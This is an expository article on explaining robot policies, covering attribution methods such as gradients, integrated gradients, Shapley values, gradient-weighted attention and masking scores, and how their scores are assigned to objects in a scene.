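# From Feature Attribution Scores to Object-Level Explanations of Robot Policies

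## Why attribution scores are hard for people to use

A robot's policy is the function that maps what the robot senses to its next action. In much recent robotics, that function is a neural network, which learns its behaviour in training as the values of thousands or billions of weights. When the robot stops in front of an open door, an engineer can't look up a line of code that explains why. Attribution methods are one response to this problem. For a given situation, they give each input, such as a distance reading, a pixel or a patch of a camera image, an attribution score for how much it influences the policy's output. But people who share a room with a robot think about its behaviour in terms of objects, places and goals, so they learn very little from a list of these scores.

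### Fifteen distances and a goal

In *Immersive Explainability* (2025), for example, de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues trained a policy for a simulated wheeled robot and showed its attribution scores to people in virtual reality. The robot's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams, casts 360 rays in a flat circle. Software divides the circle into 15 sectors and gives the policy only the shortest distance in each. The policy also receives the distance and direction of the goal. From these 17 numbers, it computes a forward speed and a turning speed at every time step. It was trained by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error guided by a score. It gained 20 points for reaching the goal, lost 20 for a collision, and lost small amounts for time taken, jerky motion and coming within 40 centimetres of an obstacle.

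Suppose the robot is driving towards its goal and slows down in front of a cardboard box. An attribution method applied to the forward speed returns one number for each of the 15 distances, for instance these:

0.41, 0.18, 0.03, 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, −0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, −0.06, 0.09, 0.27

This list is made up, but it follows the pattern that de Heuvel and colleagues report for their policy. Most scores are near zero, and nearly all the others are positive. A few readings account for most of the total, while readings from behind the robot account for little of it.

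A bystander who sees the list learns very little from it. She would first have to know that it starts with the sector straight ahead and runs anticlockwise, that each sector is 24 degrees wide, and what stood in each of them at that moment. She would also have to know that a positive score means a longer distance in that sector would make the robot drive faster, and a negative score means a shorter distance would. With distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, she could then work out that the policy would have commanded about four centimetres per second more if the reading straight ahead had been ten centimetres longer. That takes a fair amount of work, and she probably did not want to know it. The thirteenth number, for a sector off to the robot's right, might also puzzle her, because it means that an obstacle slightly closer on that side would have made the robot speed up a little.

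### What separates the scores from an answer

Her question was presumably "why did it slow down?", and the list falls short of an answer in four separate ways.

The scores are for sectors rather than for the objects in the room. A wide box can fill three sectors and so have three scores, none of which is the score for the whole box. A chair leg and the wall behind it can share one sector, and the input then omits the wall because it includes only the shortest distance in each sector. If the robot turns 24 degrees on the spot, the readings for the box move one place along the list, although nothing in the room has moved. The problem is worse with other robots. A camera policy can have scores for tens of thousands of pixels, and an arm whose policy also reads its joint torques has scores for motors, which correspond to nothing on the table in front of it. People, however, describe a robot's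 behavior in terms of objects. When de Heuvel and colleagues asked participants what rules the robot followed, almost every answer was about how the objects were arranged rather than what the robot could sense or do.

An attribution method also explains one output number at a time, but a manoeuvre usually involves more than one. To get round the box, the robot brakes and steers together. Forward speed and turning speed each have their own list of scores, and the two lists can rank the readings differently. De Heuvel and colleagues used only forward speed, because the interaction of the two speeds was too complex to communicate within their study. This simplification is sensible, but it leaves the swerve unexplained, which may be what the bystander noticed. Adding the two lists together does not obviously help, because there is no natural way to convert between metres per second and degrees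 per second.

Attribution scores also refer to a single instant, while the braking is part of a course of action that ends at the goal. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues give this as an example of what goes wrong when researchers apply methods for single decisions to sequences of them. Attribution may reveal which features influenced one action, but it does not clarify how that action serves the long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences. Research on planning, where a program works out its actions in advance, has an older remedy called the causal link, which records how one action in the plan makes a later one possible. The lidar policy has no such links because it stores no plan. Any foresight it has comes from training, which deducted 20 points for collisions, and scores for one time step do not show that history.

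Even for one output at one instant, a score measures only sensitivity, such as how much the robot's speed would change if a sensor reading changed a little. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf draw on psychology to describe the explanations people expect. People explain accidental events by causes and intentional actions by reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires behind them, and they apply the same scheme to robots. They also tend to ask with an alternative in mind, so "why did it slow down?" often means "why didn't it just drive round?" A score of 0.41 gives neither a reason in this sense nor a comparison with the alternative.

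Thellman and de Graaf propose that robots explain their intentional actions in terms of beliefs and desires. Such explanations fit how people think, but they may also lead people to credit the robot with a mind it lacks. In their study, 155 people watched a video in which a person tries to trick a robot by moving a ball while the robot looks away. 19% attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the person was deceiving it, a kind of belief that robots arguably do not form. Translating attribution scores into reasons means adding information that the scores do not contain, and that information can be false.

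### What people think a robot can sense

A bystander can misread a good explanation if she is wrong about what the robot can sense, and therefore about what it could be responding to. Thellman and Ziemke named this difficulty in *The Perceptual Belief Problem*. To make sense of a robot, people have to judge what it knows about its surroundings through perception, and most people do not understand robots' perceptual systems well enough to do so.

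Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, tested the idea by showing 155 people videos of a humanoid robot called Pepper. In one experiment, somebody put a ball into one of two baskets in front of the robot, drew a curtain between the robot and the baskets, and moved the ball to the other basket. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms each viewer glanced at before the robot pointed. With a blackout curtain, 11 of 13 such glances went to the arm on the side of the old basket, because viewers assumed that the robot, like them, could not see through the cloth. With a transparent curtain, the glances split four to six, which is consistent with guessing. These counts are small because each condition had 30 participants and most of them gave no usable glance.

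As viewers gained experience with robots whose vision didn't match these expectations, their share of correct predictions rose from 26% on the first trial to 69% on the fifth. Viewers were right 63% of the time with a written notice about the robot's abilities and 44% without one, but there were too few glances to tell whether the notice helped.

*Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar misjudgement with a physical Pepper robot, whose horizontal field of view is 54.4 degrees, compared with more than 180 for a human. The 41 participants assembled a model aeroplane and judged whether Pepper could see each part or tool they needed and hand it over. Without any aid, they were right 66% of the time, which was not clearly different from chance in the statistical test, but they rated their confidence at 5.7 out of 7. Virtual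 blocks on the table marking the edges of the robot's view raised accuracy to 95%, while confidence stayed about the same.

People can underestimate or overestimate what the lidar robot senses. It senses objects behind it, which people may not expect, so a correct explanation that highlights a shelf behind the robot may look like a malfunction. It cannot sense colour, facial expressions, anything more than six metres away, or anything above or below the plane of its rays. If it slows down while somebody waves at it, it may be reacting to the arm as an obstacle, but it cannot recognise the greeting.

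### Semantic explanations, faithful and plausible

A semantic explanation describes behaviour in terms of things people recognise, such as objects, their properties and their positions. "The robot slowed down because of the box in front of it" is a semantic explanation, unlike the list of 15 scores. But the translation from scores to words adds the word "box". The policy received a distance, and a person standing at the same distance would have produced the same number. The sentence may otherwise be correct, but it can mislead readers into thinking the robot recognised a box.

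Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two easily confused qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's decision. They write about language-processing systems, but the terms also apply to robots, where a faithful explanation accurately reflects what drives the policy's action.

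An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Suppose a robot slows down as it passes a person, and a coat stand is half hidden to the robot's left. One explanation names the person and another names the coat stand. When an experimenter reruns the scene without the person, the robot still slows down. When she puts the person back and removes the coat stand, the robot keeps its speed. The explanation that names the person is therefore plausible but unfaithful, while the one that names the coat stand is faithful, though most onlookers would have rejected it.

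Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of text generators trained on explanations written by people. The explanations these generators produce will sound right, but nothing guarantees that they match the model they describe. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a heat map over a text that marks random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these maps, even though every map would be false.

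There is evidence of this risk in language models that explain their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was incorrect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the opposite, less familiar problem. It discusses systems in which one component describes a model's internal state in text and another reconstructs the state from that text. The text could become a private code that the second component decodes exactly but no person can read, though so far this is only a possibility.

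Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Every explanation loses something by simplifying the model, so Jacovi and Goldberg think methods will probably never be strictly faithful. They would rather know how faithful is enough for a given use. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) reviewed more than 110 explanation methods in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* and found no agreed way to measure faithfulness. They also warn that a model does not necessarily use everything it encodes. For example, a translation network can represent the grammar of a sentence without using it to translate. Similarly, a researcher who finds the coat stand represented inside a policy has not yet shown that it slowed the robot.

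### From scores to a sentence

Attribution is one branch of a larger field, explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers first by what they explain (a whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action in a given situation) and then by how they explain it. Attribution scores for one time step explain a single action. Researchers have not settled on a taxonomy, and another one described in the survey puts attribution under "feature importance", separate from methods that trace behaviour back to training and methods that describe behaviour over the long term. Some methods for explaining whole policies avoid the translation problem by learning a decision tree or a set of rules that people can read, which either replaces the network or imitates it.

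Producing a semantic explanation from scores without changing the network takes four stages. First, a method computes the scores. Second, a mapping assigns them to objects in the scene, which deals with the mismatch between sectors and boxes. The third stage tracks the relevant objects over time and relates them to the robot's task or instruction, and the fourth puts the result into words. The explanation then needs to be tested for whether it is true of the policy and whether it helps people understand the robot better. The first kind of test matters because an error in one stage affects the later ones. If the mapping gives the coat stand's score to the person beside it, the final sentence will be wrong, and nobody will be able to tell from the wording.

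## Computing attribution scores for a robot's action

Researchers developed many attribution methods for classifiers, which have an obvious number to explain, such as the score for "cat". A robot's action usually has several components or is a sequence of moves, so applying these methods to a policy requires first reducing the action to one number. In the formulas below, $F(x)$ is that number, such as the lidar robot's forward speed, and $x_i$ is one part of the input $x$, such as one of the robot's 15 distances.

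### The gradient and its sign

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes and the others stay the same:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, using backpropagation, as in training. This method requires access to the network's weights but has no settings to choose. De Heuvel and colleagues chose it for its simplicity.

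A positive score in the lidar robot's list means that more free space would raise the speed. The 0.41 for the reading straight ahead therefore means that the box is slowing the robot down, though it is easy to misread as the opposite. The sign is less useful with other inputs. A positive gradient on a camera pixel means that a brighter pixel would raise the speed, but we can infer little from this about the object in the picture.

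Before showing the scores, De Heuvel and colleagues remove the sign by taking absolute values, then rescale them at each time step so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. In the made-up list for the box, the puzzling −0.06 would become about 0.15 and look like the score for any other obstacle that slows the robot slightly. The rescaling also hides the overall strength of the influence, because the top reading gets a 1 even when the policy hardly responds to any reading.

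Gradients fail as attribution scores when the output has levelled off. He, Nabil and Song (2020), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation*, illustrate this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. If $x$ is the free space ahead in metres and $f$ is the speed in metres per second, the speed rises with the free space up to one metre and then stays at 1 m/s. With two metres free, ten centimetres more or less would not change the speed, so the gradient is zero, even though the robot is driving at full speed only because the way is clear.

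Another problem is that inputs can have different units. Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2023) point out in *MAEA* that gradients can only be compared between inputs of the same order of magnitude. Pixels meet this condition, but a mixture of image features, words and previous actions does not. De Heuvel and colleagues concluded that the lidar robot's policy relies mainly on the lidar, because the goal's scores were closer to zero than the lidar's. But the score for the goal's direction is a change in speed per unit of angle, while the lidar scores are changes in speed per unit of distance. Unless the policy receives both on a common scale, the comparison depends partly on the choice of units.

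Jain and colleagues multiply each gradient by the input's value, $x_i \, \partial F / \partial x_i$, which cancels the input's units. They used this to divide the credit between the camera image, the instruction and the previous action in four policies for simulated household tasks. After training, one policy depended heavily on the image, and another depended slightly more on the instruction than on the other inputs. They also scored untrained copies of the networks with random weights. In two of the four, most of the attribution went to the previous action, so part of any such pattern may come from the network's architecture. One drawback of multiplying by the input is that an input of zero always scores zero, even though the zero point of a joint angle is arbitrary.

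### Integrated gradients and the baseline

The method of integrated gradients makes the reference point explicit. The user chooses a baseline input $x'$, and the method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A program replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. He and colleagues give 50 as the typical number of points, so the method takes roughly 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, but the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline.

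When the speed has levelled off, averaging the gradient can give a non-zero score even though the gradient at the current reading is zero, but the score can only be interpreted relative to its baseline. With a baseline of zero metres, as if the robot were walled in, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way to two metres and 0 for the second. It averages 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full speed. With an empty room as the baseline, the reading is six metres, the lidar's maximum range. The gradient is zero all the way from six to two metres, so the score is also zero. Both scores are correct, because the free space accounts for all of the speed compared with being walled in, and an obstacle two metres away makes no difference compared with an empty room.

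The baseline can also give an attribution score the opposite sign from the plain gradient, even though both describe the same braking. When the obstacle is 40 centimetres away, the robot's speed is 0.4 m/s and the plain gradient is +1. Integrated gradients with the empty room as baseline give −0.6, because the obstacle has reduced the speed by 0.6 m/s.

For object recognition, the usual baseline is a black image. For a robot, a black image could also mean a covered lens, so He et al. gave their drone a baseline with an obstacle-free depth image, zero velocity, and a goal 70 metres away. Given this input, the policy commanded a forward speed of 3.71 m/s. All their explanations are relative to that output, which can make them seem odd. For example, just after takeoff on one flight, the explanation was that the drone should turn right and slow down, where "slow down" meant flying slower than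 3.71 m/s.

Attribution is also difficult in large models. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) applied integrated gradients to vision-language navigation (VLN) policies, which guide a robot through a building using camera images and a written route instruction. They used a corrupted version of the input as the baseline. The resulting heat maps were spread thinly over the image, and they suspect that the gradients fade over the long path from the output back to the pixels.

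### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the $n$ inputs. Let $v(S)$ be the output when the inputs in the set $S$ have their actual values and all the others have baseline values. The score of input $i$ is the average change in output when it joins the others:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

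The fractions are weights. Using them gives the same result as adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging each input's contribution over the orders.

Two inputs can be added in only two orders. Suppose one lidar reading registers a box and another a stool, and the baseline for each is free space. The robot drives at 0.8 m/s with neither obstacle, 0.3 with the box alone, 0.5 with the stool alone and 0.3 with both. If the box is added first, it lowers the speed by 0.5 and the stool doesn't lower it further. If the stool is added first, it lowers the speed by 0.3 and the box lowers it by another 0.2. Averaging over the two orders gives the box a score of (−0.5 − 0.2)/2 = −0.35 and the stool a score of (0 − 0.3)/2 = −0.15. The scores add up to −0.5, the total change in speed. Removing one obstacle at a time from the full scene would instead give the stool a score of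 zero, because the box alone keeps the robot at 0.3 m/s.

This fairness requires many policy calls. The number of sets doubles with each input, so the 15 lidar readings would need 32,768 calls for one time step, and the calculation is infeasible for an image with thousands of pixels. Replacing only some inputs can also produce combinations that were absent from training, such as a narrow gap in a solid wall, and the policy's output for these may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

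In an early example of attribution for a flying robot, He and colleagues reduced the computation with DeepSHAP, an approximation that needs only one backward pass. Their drone policy took in a depth image and six numbers describing the drone's motion and the position of its goal. The network's last image-processing layer produced feature maps, which are rough images that are each bright where a certain visual pattern appears. Their method, SHAP-CAM, computed a Shapley value for each map and summed the maps weighted by these values, giving a heat map for each of the three outputs (forward speed, climbing speed and turning speed). In one scene, the map for the edges of a large stone contributed most to slowing down, while a map of its right edge and the open space beyond contributed to turning right. He and colleagues acknowledge that some explanations did not make sense and plan to improve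 the policy, which reached its goal in about 75% of flights. But the approximation could equally have caused the strange explanations, and they had no test to determine whether it or the policy was responsible.

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) use Shapley values to find which inputs a robot arm needs to finish a whole task. They split a successful run into phases and treat each kind of input in each phase as one player, for example the wrist camera in the second phase. Then they rerun the whole task with some of these inputs replaced by an average image, an average joint state or an empty instruction. Here, $v(S)$ is the robot's success rate. They sample 128 random orders of the players instead of trying them all, but with three phases and four kinds of input that would still take more than 1,500 runs of the task. However, the resulting scores include the later effects of a bad move,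 which scores for a single action omit.

### Gradient-weighted attention

Kim and Park's robot arm has a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Such a policy is built around a transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and represents each patch and each piece of text as a list of numbers called a token. Every layer updates each token by mixing in numbers from other tokens, and the attention weights determine how much each one contributes. The network already computes these weights, so making a heat map of them takes almost no extra computation.

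However, a large attention weight shows that information from a patch went into the mixture, not that it affected the action. *STAR* (2026) reports that its method for adjusting a VLA policy's internal states made the action more sensitive to the target object in every group of simulated tasks tested, without necessarily causing a visible shift in attention.

Gradient-weighted attention addresses this by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight:

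$$r_i = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left[A_{l,h}(i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial A_{l,h}(i)}\right]_+$$

Here $A_{l,h}(i)$ is the attention to patch $i$ in layer $l$ and head $h$, and the plus sign means that negative products count as zero. Each layer has several heads, which compute their mixtures in parallel. *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026) uses this version, with the score of the chosen action as $F$. Computing the gradients requires a separate run of the model in a slower mode, and the programmer has to check that this mode gives the same numbers as the normal mode. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) uses a variant that weights the heads by their sensitivity and keeps a separate score for each pair of instruction word and image patch.

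Setting negative products to zero makes heat maps tidier but loses information. If a VLN policy chooses "forward" although a half-closed door lowers the score for that action, the patches showing the door may get zero. The heat map then shows only what raised the score, although a bystander may want to know about the door. *NavBind* (2026) avoids this by recording the absolute value of the product, along with raw attention and the plain gradient.

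Some policies complicate attribution further because they refine random noise into a movement over several steps, each with its own attention. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) averages the attention over an early, a middle and a late step, then multiplies the results through all 18 layers to follow information from the patches to the action. It uses no gradients, so its maps show where information could have flowed rather than what the action was sensitive to.

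Many policies also plan several moves each time they run, and no new attribution scores can be computed until the next run. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin et al., 2026) computed gradient-weighted attention for four VLA policies. One ran ten times a second. Another, π0.5, ran once a second, predicting 50 moves and carrying out ten of them before the next run, so each attention map had to account for ten moves.

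### Random masking and the Interventional Significance Score

Masking methods do without gradients. They hide parts of the image, run the policy again and record how far the action shifts, so they also work on a policy whose weights are secret. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, developed a version for VLA policies called the Interventional Significance Score (ISS). For each time step that it scores, the algorithm does the following:

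1. It runs the policy on the original images and stores the action $a^*$.
2. It makes a blurred copy of the images.
3. It draws a random mask, which keeps each patch sharp with probability $p$ and otherwise replaces it with the blurred version.
4. It runs the policy on the mixed images and computes the squared distance between the new action $\hat a_k$ and $a^*$.
5. It adds this squared distance to the running total of every patch that the mask blurred.
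6. After $N$ masks, it divides each total by $N(1-p)$, the number of times it would expect to have blurred a patch.

As a formula, with $m_i^{(k)} = 1$ if mask $k$ keeps patch $i$ sharp and 0 if it blurs it:

$$\text{ISS}_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(1-m_i^{(k)}\big)\,\lVert \hat a_k - a^* \rVert^2$$

To save time, the algorithm can skip time steps and fill in their scores by interpolation.

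Zhang and colleagues use $p$ in two senses. In their algorithm and proof, as in the formula above, it is the probability that a patch stays sharp. In their tables of settings, it is the masking ratio, the share of patches that the mask blurs. Their preferred setting of 100 masks and $p = 0.3$ comes from the tables, so the mask blurs 30% of patches, which corresponds to $p = 0.7$ in the formula. They chose this setting because it changed the action least on average. This criterion is questionable because a setting that barely disturbs the policy does not necessarily rank the patches well.

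An ISS value means little by itself. When the algorithm blurs a patch that has no influence, it blurs other patches too, so the irrelevant patch's score includes their effect. If the masks shift the action by 0.004 on average, an irrelevant patch also scores about 0.004 instead of zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and use the scores only to rank patches. The fixed divisor adds some noise even to the ranking. With 100 masks and 30% blurring, one patch might easily be blurred 25 times and another 35 times, and the second would score about 40% higher even if neither had any influence. Dividing by the actual count would remove this difference. Zhang and colleagues decided against it because the ratio becomes unstable when the count is close to zero, but that practically never happens at their setting.

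There is also an assumption behind the squared distance. The quantity they want to measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the policy's possible actions before and after masking. If the actions follow a bell curve of fixed width $\sigma$ around a mean $\mu$, and masking shifts the mean to $\tilde\mu$, the divergence is

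$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \mu - \tilde\mu \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

and the squared distance is a perfect substitute for it. This only works if the distribution has a single peak. Suppose the robot could equally well pass the box on the left or the right. A blurred patch of wallpaper might tip it from one side to the other and get a huge score, although the policy's preferences have hardly changed. The average of the two options, meanwhile, leads straight into the box. Zhang and colleagues state this limitation and restrict the method to situations with one dominant course of action. For policies that generate actions from random noise, the two runs should also start from the same noise, or some of the measured shift will be due to chance.

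The main drawback of ISS is that it is slow. On the π0.5 policy, one ordinary policy call took 0.079 seconds and an ISS map with 100 masks took 5.18 seconds, about 66 times as long. The time grows in proportion to the number of masks, from 2.59 seconds for 50 to about 10.4 seconds for 200. Since this robot chose a new set of moves every 0.4 seconds, it would make about 13 more decisions before the first explanation was ready. Hiding the patches one at a time would be even slower, because it would take 768 policy calls for three cameras with 256 patches each. ISS is therefore a tool for analysing recordings, at least on current hardware.

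### Which number to explain

De Heuvel and colleagues compute scores for forward speed alone. These scores have a unit and a sign that people can understand, but they leave out the robot's swerve around the box.

Zhang and colleagues instead use the squared change of the whole action, which is seven joint angles and a gripper command. This score captures changes in any component but not their direction, so a patch that makes the arm speed up can get the same score as one that makes it stop. The score also depends on how the components are scaled. Suppose that masking the cardboard box changes the lidar robot's action from 0.3 m/s with a turn of 20 degrees per second to 0.8 m/s straight ahead. The squared change in speed is 0.25. The squared change in turning is 400 in degrees but only 0.12 in radians, so the choice of unit decides which component dominates. Zhang and colleagues reduce this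 problem by assuming normalised actions, but normalising does not make a centimetre of movement and the opening of a gripper equally important to the task.

Squared change also cannot be combined with a plain gradient. The change is zero at the original input, which is its minimum, so every gradient there is zero. For continuous actions, *STAR* instead treats the direction of the chosen action as fixed and explains how far the action extends in that direction. Gradients then work, but an input that only pushes the arm at right angles to that direction scores zero.

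VLN policies often choose from a short menu of moves such as "forward", "left", "right" and "stop", and there is no natural distance between "left" and "stop". Makowski and colleagues therefore work out where the moves would take the robot. In their version of ISS, the score of a mask is

$$\delta_k = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\Big[\text{MSE}\big(a_{t+j}, \tilde a^{\,k}_{t+j}\big) + \lambda\,\angle\big(\varphi_{t+j}, \tilde\varphi^{\,k}_{t+j}\big)\Big]$$

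where $a$ is the robot's position after each of $h$ moves, $\varphi$ is its heading, and the tilde marks the values after masking. The first term is the squared displacement of the path and the second is the change in heading. The factor $\lambda$, the ratio of a forward step to a turning step, settles how much turning counts against driving. This comes closest to what a bystander would see. But a path of four moves has more room to diverge than a path of one, so Makowski and colleagues do not compare raw scores between policies that plan different distances ahead.

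For integrated gradients, they use the log-likelihood of the action tokens, the pieces of text in which such a policy writes its moves:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(y_j \mid x)$$

The tokens $y_j$ stay fixed at what the policy produced, and $F$ measures how strongly the input supports them. This choice suits gradients and can show a loss of confidence before the move changes. But gradients shrink when the policy is already certain, just as they did for the levelled-off speed. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* uses the chosen action's score before it is converted into a probability. That score avoids this problem, but it can rise without the action becoming more likely if the other actions' scores rise too.

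Attribution scores also depend on which action's likelihood is used. *NavBind* uses a reference route, and *Perception Stitching* (2024) uses actions from the training data. These scores explain the policy's support for the correct action, but not what the robot did if it acted differently.

### Joint angles, velocities and torques

A robot arm adds inputs and outputs that do not appear in any image. Kim and Choi (2023), in *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, studied policies that receive a camera image along with the positions and velocities of the arm's joints, and compute a torque, or turning force, for each motor. The torques are outputs here, so the difficulty is once again to get from several numbers to one. A simple sum would be misleading because the same torque moves the hand much further at some joints than at others. Kim and Choi weight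 each motor by its effect on the hand:

$$R_i = \sum_j \alpha_j R_{ij}, \qquad \alpha_j \propto \frac{\Delta p_j}{\tau_j}$$

$R_{ij}$ is the score of input $i$ for motor $j$, and $\Delta p_j$ is how far the hand moves when only motor $j$ applies its torque $\tau_j$. If no model of the arm's mechanics is available, all motors get the same weight.

Kim and Choi compute the scores by relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution. The propagation rules assume positive numbers, which suits pixels and class scores, but joint positions and torques are often negative. If one motor turns forwards and another backwards, their contributions to an input's score can cancel out even though the input strongly affects both. They solve this by flipping the sign of negative outputs and inputs together with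 the weights attached to them. The scores then measure how much an input contributes to the movement, but not in which direction.

In simulated reaching, the image received about 20% of the total score and the state of the arm received 80%. The image-to-state split was 60 to 40 for inserting a peg into a hole, 30 to 70 for opening a door, and 35 to 65 for reaching with a real robot. In all four tasks, the image's share was high at the start and then fell, while the share of the joint positions rose. This is plausible because the arm's starting position doesn't indicate where the target is. When Kim and Choi moved the target partway through, the share of the joint positions dropped suddenly and later recovered, while the shares of the image and the velocities rose after the move.

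Two other attribution methods gave similar trends, but there is no true value to check the scores against, and all three methods work backwards through the same network, so they could share the same errors. The pattern may also be a product of the training method, which taught the policies to imitate movements that a separate program computed from the joint states alone. Some heat maps were also strange. In the door task, image points unrelated to the door scored higher than the relevant ones, yet the robot opened the door. In the reaching task, 80% of the score belonged to the arm's own joints, so an explanation that mentions only objects in the scene would leave out most of what the method found.

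## Assigning scores to objects in the scene

To turn a heat map or a list of 15 scores into an explanation about objects, a program has to work out which inputs belong to which object. Ray casting follows each lidar ray to whatever it hits and gives that object the ray's score. Mask projection adds up the scores of the image patches that an object covers. Object removal deletes the object and measures how the policy's output changes, so it doesn't need scores for rays or patches. These methods can rank the same objects differently.

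### Following the rays

De Heuvel and colleagues built their virtual room in a game engine, so their program knows which object each lidar ray hits. After dropping the signs of the gradients and rescaling them as before, the program gives each object the score of the ray that hits it. If several rays hit the same object, it keeps the highest score. As formulas, with $g_i$ for the gradient of ray $i$ and $R_o$ for the set of rays that hit object $o$:

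$$g^*_i = \frac{|g_i| - \min_j |g_j|}{\max_j |g_j| - \min_j |g_j|}, \qquad S_o = \max_{i \in R_o} g^*_i$$

The headset then shows a white outline around each object, and the width of the outline is proportional to $S_o$.

Suppose the cardboard box from the earlier example fills the sector straight ahead and the sectors on either side, with gradients of 0.41, 0.18 and 0.27. After rescaling, these become 1, 0.44 and 0.66, so the box gets an object score of 1 and the thickest outline in the room. The bystander can see at a glance that the box matters most, which she could not have seen from the list.

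De Heuvel and colleagues treat the goal as context, so they mark it separately and don't outline it. The goal still affects the objects' scores. In one of their example scenes, the policy was most sensitive to the obstacle between the robot and the goal. A viewer sees that obstacle glow but can't tell from the outline that the goal's position is the reason.

Ray casting can also credit the wrong object when several objects share a sector, which is about 1.3 metres wide at a range of three metres. Suppose one of a sector's 24 rays hits a chair leg and the other 23 hit the wall behind it. If the program gave the sector's score to everything its rays hit, the wall would score as high as the chair, although the policy never received the distance to the wall. The program should therefore follow only the shortest ray in each sector. De Heuvel and colleagues' illustrations show 15 rays rather than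 360, which suggests that their program does this.

Assigning the score to the object hit by the shortest ray can still mislead. If a person stands five centimetres behind the chair leg in the same sector, the chair gets the whole score and the person gets none. Yet without the chair, the reading would grow by only five centimetres and the robot would behave almost the same. The gradient correctly identifies the reading that the policy used, but a bystander would take the outline to mean that the robot slowed down for the chair and would have kept its speed without it.

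### Adding up the patches under a mask

A camera policy has no rays to follow, so a program needs a segmentation mask, the set of pixels that belong to one object. Darwish and colleagues combine masks with gradient-weighted attention to monitor robot arms while they work. They first scale the patch scores $a_p$ so that they add up to one over the whole image. The object score is then

$$s_o = \sum_p a_p \, c_{p,o}$$

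where $c_{p,o}$ is the fraction of patch $p$ that object $o$ covers.

For example, a cup might cover all of a patch with a score of 0.10, half of a patch with 0.06 and a fifth of a patch with 0.20. Its object score is 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.17. If the robot's gripper covers the rest of the third patch, the gripper gets the remaining 0.16 of that patch's score.

This division assumes that influence is spread evenly over a patch. If the policy responded only to the cup's handle within the third patch, the cup should have received the full 0.20 and scored 0.33. The formula can't account for this because it uses only areas. The error matters most for small or thin objects, which consist mainly of edge patches.

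Transformer layers mix information between patches, so by the later layers the token at the cup's position may also carry information about the plate beside it. *SegDAC* (2025), which builds a policy's inputs from masks and the patches that overlap them, warns that this overlap reflects only position, not the context that the patch representations carry. A high score at the cup's position is therefore weaker evidence about the cup than it looks.

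### Maximum, mean or sum

De Heuvel and colleagues keep the highest score for each object, while Darwish and colleagues add the scores up. This choice alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose two lidar rays hit a chair and five hit a wall:

| Object | Ray scores | Maximum | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Wall | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

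The chair ranks first by the maximum and the mean, while the wall ranks first by the sum. The policy and its gradients are the same in each case, so neither ranking is a calculation error.

Summing relevance over an object's pixels is usually criticised for favouring large objects. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) use this sum in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mostly for policies that play video games. They list sensitivity to an object's size, colour and edges among the known weaknesses of heat maps, so they compare the same object under different conditions instead of comparing different objects. They use the same 50 images throughout training, so if the ball's score rises, the network must have changed, because the ball's size has not. This works for research on training, but it doesn't help a bystander who wants to know whether the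 chair or the wall mattered more. The method also requires every chosen object to appear in every image without overlapping another, but a robot's gripper overlaps whatever it is holding.

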